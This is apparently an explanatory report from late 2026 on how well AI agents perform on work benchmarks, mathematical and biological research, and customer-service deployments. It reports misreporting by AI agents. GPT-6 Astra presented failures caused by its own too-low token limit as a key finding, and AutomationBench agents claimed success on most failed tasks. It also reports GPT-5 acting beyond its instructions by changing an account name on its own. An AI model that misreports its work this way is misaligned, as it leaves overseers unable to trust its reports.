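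The gap between the leading models is also small. The first-place model passed 56 tasks and the sixth-place model passed 50, so a few lucky results could reorder the list. The models differ much more in how much computation they use. Opus 5.5 generated 21.5 million tokens to pass 53 tasks, while GPT-6 Astra passed 52 with 5.1 million.

GDPx is difficult even for the best current models. Its makers chose fields where they expect the most capable models to matter most, such as chip design, biology, finance and AI research itself. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests built to mirror the whole economy include many tasks for which an expensive model isn't worth its price. GDPx leaves out government and real estate for this reason.

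Opus 5.5 led with 12% when the benchmark appeared on November 1. By the end of the month, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 16.4%. Gemini 4 Carbon, the leader on Agents' Last Exam, came fifth with 10.9%.

Some of the lost points come from refusals. OpenAI and Anthropic run safety filters that can block work in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended), and a blocked task counts against the model. Kan and colleagues also publish a second ranking that leaves out these three fields and gives partial credit in law and finance. This ranking is a better measure of the models' ability, but the first is more useful to a company choosing a model for drug research, because it counts refusals.

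### Epoch's tests on its own jobs

Epoch AI studies trends in AI, and its staff regularly design charts, write short reports and plan experiments. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks from this work. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, roughly the information a new employee would have, and one attempt at each task with no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

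Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch would have rejected or returned the work on every task if an employee had submitted it, so the 65% is not the share of the work that the models could do. The criteria they met may also have been the easier ones. For example, the models could suggest promising research topics but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

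GPT-6 Astra made one particularly serious mistake when it had to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the token limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A careless reader could have published this finding, because nothing in the write-up would have looked wrong. An experienced researcher who saw that many blank answers would have checked the settings first.

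For the design task, Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic. Fable 5.1 put so much information into the chart that it was hard to read, while Epoch's own designer made a simple one. In general, models did better on coding and data analysis than on work where they had to infer a standard from examples or decide what mattered. Models with publicly available weights struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

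A second round in November included newer models, but none met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. The two are about equal on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, which combines many benchmarks, so the index is evidently a poor guide to which model does better work, at least at Epoch. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

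Epoch has nevertheless handed some work over to models. It removed a basic charting task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing tasks makes the scores harder to interpret over time. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the average could stay at 65% even as its staff delegate more work.

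### Why the same model scores so differently

The table shows how far apart the results for one model can be. The two Agents' Last Exam versions are listed separately.

| Model | Higher result | Lower result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GDPval: 71% | RLI: 2.5% |
| Opus 4.6 | APEX-Agents: 30% | RLI: 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Agents' Last Exam, June: 24.0% | RLI: 6.3% |
| Fable 5 | Agents' Last Exam, June: 22.0% | RLI: 15.8% |
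| Opus 5.5 | Agents' Last Exam v1.1: 43.4% | GDPx: 12% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Agents' Last Exam v1.1: 45.9% | GDPx: 10.9% |

GPT-5.2's results are the most puzzling, because GDPval and RLI define success in almost the same way. In both, people compare the agent's work with a professional's, and a tie counts as success. Both give the agent a clear brief and only the files it needs. RLI's projects take people about four times as long on average as GDPval's, but length is probably not the main reason the results differ, since agents do no worse on the longer projects within RLI.

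The more likely explanation is the kind of work. GDPval mostly asks for documents and spreadsheets, which an agent can produce by writing text and code. RLI is limited to projects whose results evaluators could see or hear, so it contains a lot of design, animation and music. An agent can place every object in a 3D scene with code and still not notice that the result looks wrong. Agents are also still weak at using the graphical programs that would let them inspect it. They can fail even at quick jobs, such as writing down the notes of a recorded piece of music, although they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

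The software available in the early RLI tests made this worse. Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 do not run on Linux, so agents had to use free alternatives. In another of the original harnesses, agents relied on Google's Veo model to make videos, and it often garbled on-screen text. With better tools, GPT-5.2 might have completed some of the projects it failed.

Partial credit explains other differences. Suppose a job has ten requirements, and an agent has a 93% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It will meet 93% of them on average but complete the whole job only 48% of the time (0.93^10 ≈ 0.48). In practice, mistakes tend to cluster, which narrows the gap, but it is still large. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 77.4% on Agents' Last Exam with partial credit and 45.9% without it. Epoch's 65% also includes partial credit, so comparing it with Fable 5's 15.8% on RLI would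 make Epoch's tasks look much easier to automate, even though the leading models had finished none of them to standard.

Which figure matters depends on who will use the result. An analyst who plans to edit a draft anyway benefits from a report that is 80% right, but a client waiting for a ring design to send to a jeweler needs a complete file.

The effect of missing context is harder to see in the scores. A GDPval task contains everything the agent needs to know, apart from facts it can look up, whereas an employee usually has to find out which spreadsheet is current, what the client disliked last time and which rules nobody wrote down. APEX-Agents imitates some of this by including irrelevant files, and Epoch's tests come closer by using a real workplace. But the agents in Epoch's tests could not ask a colleague a question or revise their work after feedback. The tests therefore probably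 underestimate what an agent can do with a supervisor who answers questions and gives feedback, but they overestimate what it can do for someone who gives it a vague request and never checks the result.

A single ranking of models would therefore be misleading, and a law firm and an animation studio could reasonably pick different ones. In June, GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead of Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam. On RLI a month later, Fable 5 completed two and a half times as many projects as GPT-5.5.

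### How much of the labor market the tests cover

Even together, these benchmarks cover a small part of paid work. Mazeika and colleagues compared earlier agent tests with jobs posted on Upwork and found that the tests concentrated on software engineering and on web research and writing, while the jobs were spread much more widely across design, marketing, administration, audio, video and other fields. Researchers had mostly tested the kinds of work that models were already relatively good at.

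RLI corrects some of this imbalance, but it covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. It leaves out projects that involve physical work or conversations with a client. It also excludes back-end programming, which builds the parts of a website that visitors never see, and search engine optimization, which evaluators could judge only after months of website traffic. Coding agents are good at much of back-end programming, so including it would probably raise the automation rate, though including projects with demanding clients might lower it.

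GDPval covers a wider range of occupations, but only those with a lot of digital work, and it tests only separate tasks. An AI agent might draft a real estate agent's listings and contracts well, but the job also includes showing houses to buyers, so a high score on the drafting does not show that the job could disappear. Brand and Burnham argue that even AI agents with near-perfect scores on GDPval, RLI and APEX-Agents would change how people in these professions work more than replace them. People would spend less time producing documents and more time planning, delegating and checking the results.

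A company deciding what to delegate will probably find Epoch's method more useful than any public leaderboard. The company can take a dozen recent jobs, give an agent the files the employee had, and ask the person who normally approves the work whether they would accept the result. A trial this small won't produce a precise success rate, but it may show which work the company can delegate. Epoch found that it could hand over its basic charts but should keep its designer.

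## Scientific and mathematical research

AI agents have achieved more in mathematics than in any other kind of research, largely because a computer can check a proof. Searches through scientific data are harder to check because they produce candidates that someone has to test in a laboratory. When an agent designs a whole study, it may take months to find out whether the design was good, and experts may still disagree.

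### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial progress on 372 open mathematics problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the manuscripts cover about 9% of them. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

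The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate the cost of that computation at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, OpenAI paid about 11 times that for each problem with a result, which is still little for a problem that mathematicians may have worked on for decades.

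For the October results, OpenAI supplied the problems and the prompts, and the model found the proofs and wrote the papers. Two months earlier, people had done more of the writing, preparing the manuscripts for OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* together with the model. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the October results, so outsiders can't tell whether the other prompts contained useful hints. By their count, OpenAI reports full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%.

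One of the most important results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis places all the zeros that matter on a single line, where their real part is 1/2. In a 199-page paper, the model proved that none of them has a real part above 7/8, so the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8). Nobody had previously excluded zeros from a strip of any fixed width. OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for this problem, so it probably took far more than three hours of computation. Anthropic proved the full hypothesis, in a more general form, the following month.

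OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair a proof. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that more errors would probably turn up.

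Other papers depend on each other in this way too. One concludes that no algorithm can tell, for every equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, addition and multiplication, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its proof uses two other new results from the same release, and an error in either could invalidate the proof.

### What a machine-checked proof establishes

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. It addresses what the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a trust bottleneck. No mathematician can personally verify every result they need, so they tend to rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust. With a Lean proof, they can build on a result from a stranger or an AI model.

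About 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language. None of the three withdrawn papers had any.

Lean checks only that a proof establishes the statement in the code, so a person still has to compare that statement with the one in the paper. Xena gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Someone could easily write this in Lean for all "natural numbers" and forget that Lean counts zero as one of them. The statement would then be false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept a proof that it is false, and a careless reader could mistake that for a disproof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

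For about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture about multiplicity in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and it published the code it had, some of which was unfinished.

Comparing the statements can take a lot of work. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The statement alone depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Most of these were not in Lean's trusted library, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Running the check can also be hard. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the author's computer ran out of memory while checking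 it, so Anthropic gave them access to a machine with 96 processor cores.

An OpenAI model's 18-page solution to a geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős grew to 1.2 million lines in Lean, according to Epoch AI. Lean proofs get this long partly because they must include every earlier result they rely on that the Lean library lacks.

A proof can also be correct without anyone understanding it. The October release includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. The proof has a Lean certificate, but the next day the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans had understood almost none of the proofs in the release. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward this conjecture for most of her career. She could not read the paper without AI help and found its central construction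 bizarre.

Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) replies that people have always written unclear proofs too, especially in early versions. As a graduate student, the post's author spent many hours checking every step of a handwritten manuscript, but his advisor wanted to hear the intuition behind it, and he had none to offer. Readers of the new papers can at least ask an AI model when they get stuck. They may also get better versions, since Claude writes up proofs more clearly than OpenAI's model did.

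Agents have kept producing major results since then. In December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere also has its smooth structure. One counterexample is enough to disprove it, and GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof of one. The accompanying papers also argue that there are infinitely many counterexamples, but Lean did not check that claim.

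### A faster way to connect a network

Suppose a power company wants to connect several towns and knows what a line between each pair would cost. The cheapest set of lines that connects them all is called a minimum spanning tree. Computer scientists have studied algorithms for finding one for decades, and they measure them by how running time grows with m, the number of possible lines. No algorithm can beat linear time, meaning time proportional to m, because it has to look at every line at least once.

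Lecture notes from the University of Illinois describe two earlier algorithms that came close. Karger, Klein and Tarjan found a linear-time algorithm in 1995, but it relies on random choices. The fastest method without randomness, published by Chazelle in 2000, takes time proportional to m × α, where α grows extremely slowly and is below 5 for any network that could exist in practice.

On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a linear-time algorithm that needs no randomness. They wrote that the main ideas came entirely from GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they had verified, simplified and clarified the result, which gave other people a version they could follow. Aaronson (2026) discusses that week's results in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The discovery's value is in settling the question. It will hardly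 speed up the planning of real networks, because α was already so small.

Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture on the same day. Since the 1970s, researchers had considered this question in the theory of computation a step toward solving the P versus NP problem. Aaronson notes that Anthropic's proof gives a stronger bound than OpenAI's. That both companies succeeded on the same day suggests that such results no longer depend on one exceptional model.

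### An enzyme system in the DNA databases

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that biologists adapted for editing genes. If every agent ran the whole time, they did about 20,000 hours of work, which would take a single agent running continuously more than two years.

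A search like this suits agents because the databases are huge and a program can compare sequences quickly. But a gene's sequence only suggests what its protein does. To find out, biologists usually have to produce the protein and see how it behaves in a test tube or a living cell. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does, so it is too early to say whether it will be useful.

Who found it first is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026). He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought a more likely explanation was that people had guided the search to a greater extent than the company suggested. Anthropic told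 The New York Times that Claude does not train on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot read them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

If Anthropic is right about the transcripts, the Copenhagen team's work did not reach the agents that way, but it is still unclear how much direction people gave them. Agents told to look for anything unusual near known CRISPR genes would have much less left to discover than agents asked for new enzymes of any kind. Complete prompts and trajectories would help to answer this, as they would for OpenAI's mathematics. A hint would not make a proof less valid, but it would weaken a claim that agents made a discovery on their own.

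### Tests of scientific work

Terminal-Bench Science extends Terminal-Bench, including its use of automatic tests, to scientific tasks. On the first version, GPT-6 Astra scored 64.6% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%. Their predecessors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, scored 22.4% and 21.4%.

Other scientific benchmarks improved much less between the same two OpenAI models. The table shows results that OpenAI reported, in percent.

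| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 22.4 | 64.6 | +42.2 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 83.0 | 97.6 | +14.6 |
| GeneBench Pro (genetics) | 32.3 | 37.1 | +4.8 |
| MedChemBench (medicinal chemistry) | 47.4 | 49.3 | +1.9 |
| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 59.9 | 60.3 | +0.4 |

Each benchmark has its own tasks and grading, so the scores themselves are little help in judging which science is hardest for AI, and changes in score from one model to the next are more informative. One new model nearly tripled its predecessor's score on Terminal-Bench Science and solved almost all of the hardest FrontierMath problems, but was barely better than its predecessor at the life sciences. Its mathematics score would probably have risen further if it had not been so close to 100%.

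None of this shows that an agent could run a study from start to finish. An automatic test can check whether an analysis produces the right number, but not whether the question was worth asking or whether a different experiment would have answered it better. In Epoch AI's tests on its own work, which come closer to measuring this, even the best models tended to reuse existing ideas and miss the key findings.

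### Slow and ambiguous feedback

An agent that finds something on 9% of problems is very useful if a computer can throw out the failures. In a laboratory, ruling out each failure takes time and money. If an agent proposes 11 enzymes, only one of which works, and each takes six weeks to test, a laboratory that can test only one at a time might need 66 weeks to find it. The agent would have to be much more accurate to be as useful to biologists as it is to mathematicians.

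Experimental results can also be hard to interpret. If a drug has no effect on a sample of cells, the idea behind it may be wrong, the dose may have been too low, or the cells may have been contaminated. If it seems to have an effect, the result may be due to chance. An agent that finds a gap in a proof knows where to look for the mistake, but after a failed experiment it may have several explanations and no quick way to choose between them.

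The same difference affects training. A proof checker can score a model's attempts at the speed of a computer, but no laboratory can run an experiment for every attempt. Developers can train models on simulations or on old experiments with known results, but a model may learn the simulation's errors, or get better at reproducing old findings without getting better at making new ones.

Some scientific work is closer to mathematics than to laboratory biology in how quickly results can be checked. For example, an agent can test a faster program for simulating molecules against the old one within minutes. Mathematics has slow parts too, such as deciding which problems deserve attention and finding an explanation that other people can use.

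### More hypotheses than anyone can test

Many scientists already seem to notice this imbalance. For *AI in Science: Early Insights*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. On average, the scientists believed AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and nearly half used it every day. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

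The scientists estimated the seven hours themselves, and METR's first trial with programmers showed how wrong such estimates can be. Google also sells AI. The answers about backlogs are probably more reliable, because a scientist can count untested ideas more easily than hours AI might have saved. Still, they don't prove that AI caused the growth, since a laboratory's backlog also grows when it loses staff or funding.

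A longer backlog of untested ideas can be useful. A laboratory that can test five ideas a month may learn more by choosing the best five of 20 than by testing the only five it has, provided someone can tell which are best. But better ideas do not make the experiments faster. If a study takes ten months, seven of them in the laboratory, an agent that halves the time for everything else shortens the study by only six weeks.

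## Customer service and back-office work

Customer service and back-office jobs, such as approving claims or updating customer records, mostly involve handling short requests according to written rules. A company can check many of the results in its own databases within seconds. But a wrong refund or a parcel sent to an old address affects a customer immediately, so companies have tended to give these agents much less freedom than programmers give coding agents.

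### One support request, five designs

Suppose a customer writes to an online lamp shop. Her desk lamp arrived with a cracked shade, she wants a replacement, and she is moving on Friday.

In the simplest design, software sends her message and the shop's returns policy to a model, which drafts a reply in a single call. An employee looks up the order, arranges the replacement, corrects the draft and sends it. Ge and colleagues note that Anthropic's guide recommends testing a single call first and adding more only if that isn't enough.

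A chain does more of the work, in a fixed sequence of steps. One model call extracts the order number and the fault, then ordinary code finds the order, checks that it is less than 30 days old and books a replacement. A second model call writes the reply. This works for almost every cracked lamp. But the developer didn't set up the first call to extract a new address, so this replacement goes to the apartment the customer has just left.

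With routing, a model first sorts each message into a category, such as damaged goods, billing or change of address, and each category has its own chain. Easy categories can use a cheaper model. The lamp message belongs in two categories, so half of it goes unanswered unless the developer has added a rule that sends such messages to an employee.

An orchestrator is a model call that splits the message into subtasks, here a replacement and a change of address, and passes each one on. It still has to put them in the right order, because the shop must change the address before it ships the lamp.

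An open-ended agent gets tools for reading orders, checking stock, changing customer details and booking shipments, and it chooses its own steps, so developers don't have to foresee every case. For example, it may find that the lamp is out of stock until Monday, work out that a new one would arrive after the move, and ask for the new address before booking anything.

The same freedom allows mistakes that a chain can't make. In one test by Ritchie and colleagues, a customer asking about graphics cards mentioned that the name on the account should be Sarah Kim, to help the shop find it. GPT-5 took this as an instruction to change the name. A chain with no step for changing names could not have done that.

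### What companies had built by late 2025

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on which designs companies use. It draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of people who build agents, both conducted between April and November 2025. Of the 306 valid survey responses, 86 described systems in production or in a pilot, and the main results cover only those 86. Respondents could skip questions, so some percentages are based on few answers.

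| Finding | Share | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Raising productivity is a reason for using the agent | 80% | 66 survey answers |
| The agent runs at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| Users can wait minutes or longer for a result | 66% | 53 survey answers |
| People evaluate the agent's output | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| The team prompts an existing model without retraining it | 70% | 20 interviews |
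| Developers set the sequence of steps in advance | 80% | 20 interviews |
| The team has no benchmark of its own | 75% | 20 interviews |

Ten steps is few compared with the roughly 90 tool calls that the invoice-matching agent described earlier needed, and 47% of the systems in the survey ran fewer than five steps. The teams said they limited the number of steps because hard problems caused more errors, agents planned differently from one run to the next, and every step added delay.

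The teams also had practical reasons not to retrain models. Retraining takes a lot of work, and a team has to repeat it when the provider releases a new version. Two teams said that existing models already met their needs. Only one of the 20 used a model trained with reinforcement learning, even though that method produced much of the recent progress in agents. Upgrades can cause trouble even without retraining, because a team tunes its prompts and tests to one model's behavior, so one team kept old models running alongside new ones.

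Most teams used the strongest commercial models they could get, because the cost of running them was negligible next to the pay of a nurse or a senior engineer.

Delays of minutes were acceptable because the work would otherwise have waited for a busy person. Teams reported that their agents were still about ten times faster than people. Fifteen of the 20 systems could work in the background, and some collected requests and processed them overnight. Delays were mainly a problem for voice agents, because callers expect replies at the speed of conversation.

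Teams relied on human evaluation because most business tasks have no equivalent of software tests. Pan and colleagues call it the primary method, but respondents could choose more than one, and 52% used a language model as a judge. In the interviews, every team with an automated judge also had people review some of the judge's decisions.

The case studies, all anonymous, include examples of these limits. One agent helps clinicians get approval from insurers. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. The model works through each stage by itself but can't change their order. Its developers may learn of a mistake only much later, when a patient's approval is delayed or somebody loses money.

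Another agent helps software engineers investigate incidents. It can read from the live systems and write a bug report, but it can't change those systems, so a wrong diagnosis wastes an engineer's time without making the outage worse. A third helps sales staff look after customers. It has a strict limit on response time, and its team is one of the few that retrained a model. Only one of the 20 teams let an agent explore freely, and that agent worked in a closed test environment with automatic checks before any change went live.

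About half of the surveyed systems served the company's own employees, and 40% served outside customers. Interviewees said they started with employees because mistakes there did less harm and a colleague could step in.

The sample has serious limits. Pan and colleagues recruited participants through their professional networks, an agent conference, a developers' meetup and an online course, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. The 70% figure for prompting comes from 14 of 20 teams. Even if those teams had been chosen at random, the true share could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. Pan and colleagues advise treating the results as evidence of how practitioners work rather than as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

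A more basic problem is that the study covers only agents that had reached users. If the companies whose agents failed used equally short, fixed sequences of steps, simplicity doesn't explain why the others succeeded. Only 39% of survey respondents had compared their agent with the software or people it might replace, so many could not say how much of an improvement it was.

### Whether companies have loosened control

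The teams in the study used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, which are far weaker than those of late 2026, so the teams' caution could now be out of date. But indirect evidence suggests that business agents still work under close supervision.

At a large data-mining conference in August 2026, researchers from Georgetown University, Bloomberg, Salesforce, Microsoft and Bayer taught a course on deploying agents. The course outline, *Agents in the Wild* (Yang, Venkit and colleagues, 2026), still recommends separate verification, fallback procedures and human supervision. In September, Knight (2026) reported in *Customer service AI adoption outpaces orchestration* that most customer service departments had adopted AI, but few had connected their systems well enough for it to resolve a request completely. An agent that can't reach the shipping system has to hand over the lamp request,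 however capable its model is.

Some makers of consumer agents have gone back to using people for some tasks. *Людей дратує коли їм дзвонить ШІ агент, частина компаній повертає людей-операторів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the startup Dazzle AI passes certain tasks to human contractors. Its head, Marissa Mayer, said that leading models are very good at finding companies to repair a roof but may make mistakes when booking and scheduling the job. Another startup, Duckbill, sells other agent makers access to contract workers. It breaks tasks such as phoning a doctor's office into pieces small enough for an average adult to do reliably. Both startups earn money from having people in the process, so their accounts are not neutral.

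Coding has moved faster, and OpenAI's sales agent already contacts customers itself. But Ge and colleagues reviewed 355 papers on building agents and found many controlled tests and much less evidence from sustained operation, so it is hard to tell whether companies still need their limits on agents or just haven't revisited them.

### Results in customer service

Vendors of service agents often advertise their resolution rate, the share of requests that the software closes without human help. This rate is easy to inflate because a request can count as resolved even if the customer gave up and closed the chat, or called back the next day about the same problem. Buyers should ask how the vendor counts both cases and which requests it left out.

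Handling time is easier to measure. PYMNTS's *L'Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) reports that the cosmetics company's advisers used to spend ten minutes clicking through about 15 screens to issue a discount code. They now type a prompt, and the time to handle a case has fallen by 64%. An adviser who did nothing but handle cases could therefore deal with almost three times as many. However, the figure covers only the company's side of the conversation, and a faster reply may still be wrong. Advisers also still decide whether a customer should get a discount, so the tool assists them more than it replaces them.

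Success is easier to measure in simulations because the grader knows the right outcome. On a corrected version of a test in which models act as airline service agents, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 82.1% of the tasks, according to Princeton HAL's leaderboard, which also scores consistency. Newer models have since replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, real customers are less predictable than simulated ones, and an airline's real policies are longer.

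So far, few companies have cut staff. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey by the research firm Gartner of 275 customer service and support leaders, 21% of whom said their organization had cut human agents because of AI. Those organizations cut their workforce by 16.7% on average. If the other 79% cut nobody because of AI, the average reduction across all the organizations surveyed is about 3.5%.

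That is a modest effect for an occupation that often tops lists of jobs at risk. The true effect may be larger, because a company that stops replacing people who leave might not describe this as a reduction. It could also be smaller, because a company looks better if it attributes job cuts to AI rather than to falling sales.

Customers' resistance to chatbots is another reason for caution. In a poll of 1,001 US adults for Parloa, which sells service agents, more than half said they had tried to get around a chatbot, and 13.6% trusted AI with complex requests (Tangermann (2026), in *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI*). But about 85% said they would probably accept an automated system that solved their problem nine times out of ten. Parloa has a commercial interest in persuading companies that they need better agents, but people's irritation with bad ones is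 believable.

### AutomationBench

*AutomationBench* tests whether an agent can carry out a business process across several programs. It comes from Zapier, whose software connects other companies' applications. Shepard and Salimans (2026) used language models to write the tasks, based on processes that Zapier's customers automate. The tasks cover sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources, in simulated versions of 47 applications.

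In one task, the agent receives a message that the company has closed a deal with Meridian Corp. The agent must mark the deal as won and notify the right team. The customer database contains three similar names. One spreadsheet has two exchange rates and another has two classifications for the customer, and in each case only the newer entry is valid. The rules for who gets the notice are in an old email. They also require a message to a second team if the customer has a serious support case open. Meridian has one, filed under its parent company.

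The agent can't ask anyone a question. It has one tool for searching descriptions of what the applications can do and another for sending requests to the applications. When the agent stops, a program inspects the simulated company. For the Meridian task, the program makes six checks, three of which confirm that the wrong teams did not get the notice. Without those three, an agent could pass by emailing everybody. A task counts as completed only if every check passes.

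In April, the best model on Zapier's AutomationBench, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 9.9% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra reached 41.4% in September, according to OpenAI. By late November, the top score on the *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* was 56.3%, at $1.69 per task, and the runner-up scored 54.3% at $0.88 per task. Zapier has revised the benchmark since April, so corrected tasks could explain part of the rise, but they are unlikely to explain most of it.

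The best task completion rates vary by department. Zapier lists 68% for marketing and operations, 65% for finance, 59% for sales, 46% for support and 43% for human resources. Finance had looked like the hardest area in July, when *Announcing AutomationBench-AA*, by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, reported that models completed about a third of the objectives there, compared with roughly 60% in support and operations. Those averages included weak models and gave partial credit, while Zapier's figures count only tasks the best model fully completed, so comparing them doesn't show that finance has become easier relative to support.

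Artificial Analysis scores the same private tasks more leniently, by the share of objectives a model completes without breaking a business rule. Every model it tested in July broke rules, from 0.46 times per task for the best to 1.26 for the worst. The top score has since risen from 48.6% to 79.3%, achieved by Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which completes 94% of objectives if rule violations are ignored (Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*).

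As on Agents' Last Exam, a model can do nearly all of what a company asks and still leave a mistake in a large share of tasks. A typical task has about 18 checks, so even rare mistakes add up.

Agents often report success on tasks they have failed. In Shepard and Salimans' analysis, Opus 4.7 did so in 72% of its failed tasks, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91%, so a manager who read only the closing messages would have missed most of the failures. Some agents processed part of a list of emails and then wrote a summary as if they had finished. Others looked for a record where they expected it, found nothing and stopped.

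The scores don't show what share of real business processes an agent could take over, because Zapier started from processes that customers found difficult to set up and made the tasks harder wherever models did well. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, scored 1.5% on the main test but 97% on a separate set of simple tasks with explicit instructions.

### Fixed steps or free choice

Haiku's 97% is a good argument for fixed steps. If a company can describe a process exactly, a small model can carry it out cheaply. Suppose a shop receives 10,000 requests a month and 8,000 of them are simple. At AutomationBench prices, sending everything to the top model would cost $16,900. Sending the simple requests to Haiku at $0.18 each and the rest to the top model would cost $4,820.

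Fixed steps are also easier to test and repair. If the insurance agent gives a wrong answer, its developers can check the coverage lookup, the medical review and the risk check one at a time. Faults in an open-ended agent are harder to locate. Ge and colleagues report that users complained Anthropic's research agent missed information that was easy to find. Its developers couldn't tell whether the searches, the choice of sources or the tools caused the problem until they added detailed logging.

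However, many companies chose their limits for models that would have failed nearly all of these tasks, and the best model now completes more than half. Fixed designs also become more complicated over time, because every unusual request needs another branch or instruction. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 12% of systems had prompts longer than 10,000 tokens, and interviews suggested that prompts often get this long because teams keep adding exceptions and policies. At that point, a capable model with a clearly stated policy may be easier to maintain.

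A company can also restrict the model's tools and let it choose the order of the steps. When Shepard and Salimans gave Gemini 3.1 Pro only the tools it needed for each task, instead of making it search through about 500 functions, its score rose from 9.6% to 14.3%. Similarly, the lamp shop could route complaints about damaged goods to an agent that can read orders, check stock, correct a delivery address and book a replacement, but has no tool for issuing refunds or changing account names.

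Fixed steps are still the better choice for common requests with a known path, because a stronger model costs more and adds little. The waste is in the messages that a chain of fixed steps can't handle and passes to an employee, such as the one about the lamp and the move. An agent could investigate those and propose a solution for the employee to approve. If employees accept nearly all of its proposals for one kind of request over several months, the shop has a reason to let the agent handle those requests without approval.

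## Acting through tools, code and the screen

The lamp shop's agent can act only through tools that a developer has written for it. Other agents write and run their own programs, or operate software with a mouse and keyboard as a person does. Many products combine these methods. The same model can be much more accurate, faster or cheaper with one method than with another.

### Tool calls

Engineers call the entry for a tool in the prompt its schema. The one for the shop's stock tool might look like this:

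```
name: check_stock
description: Returns the number in stock and the next delivery date.
arguments: product_id (text, required), for example "LAMP-207"
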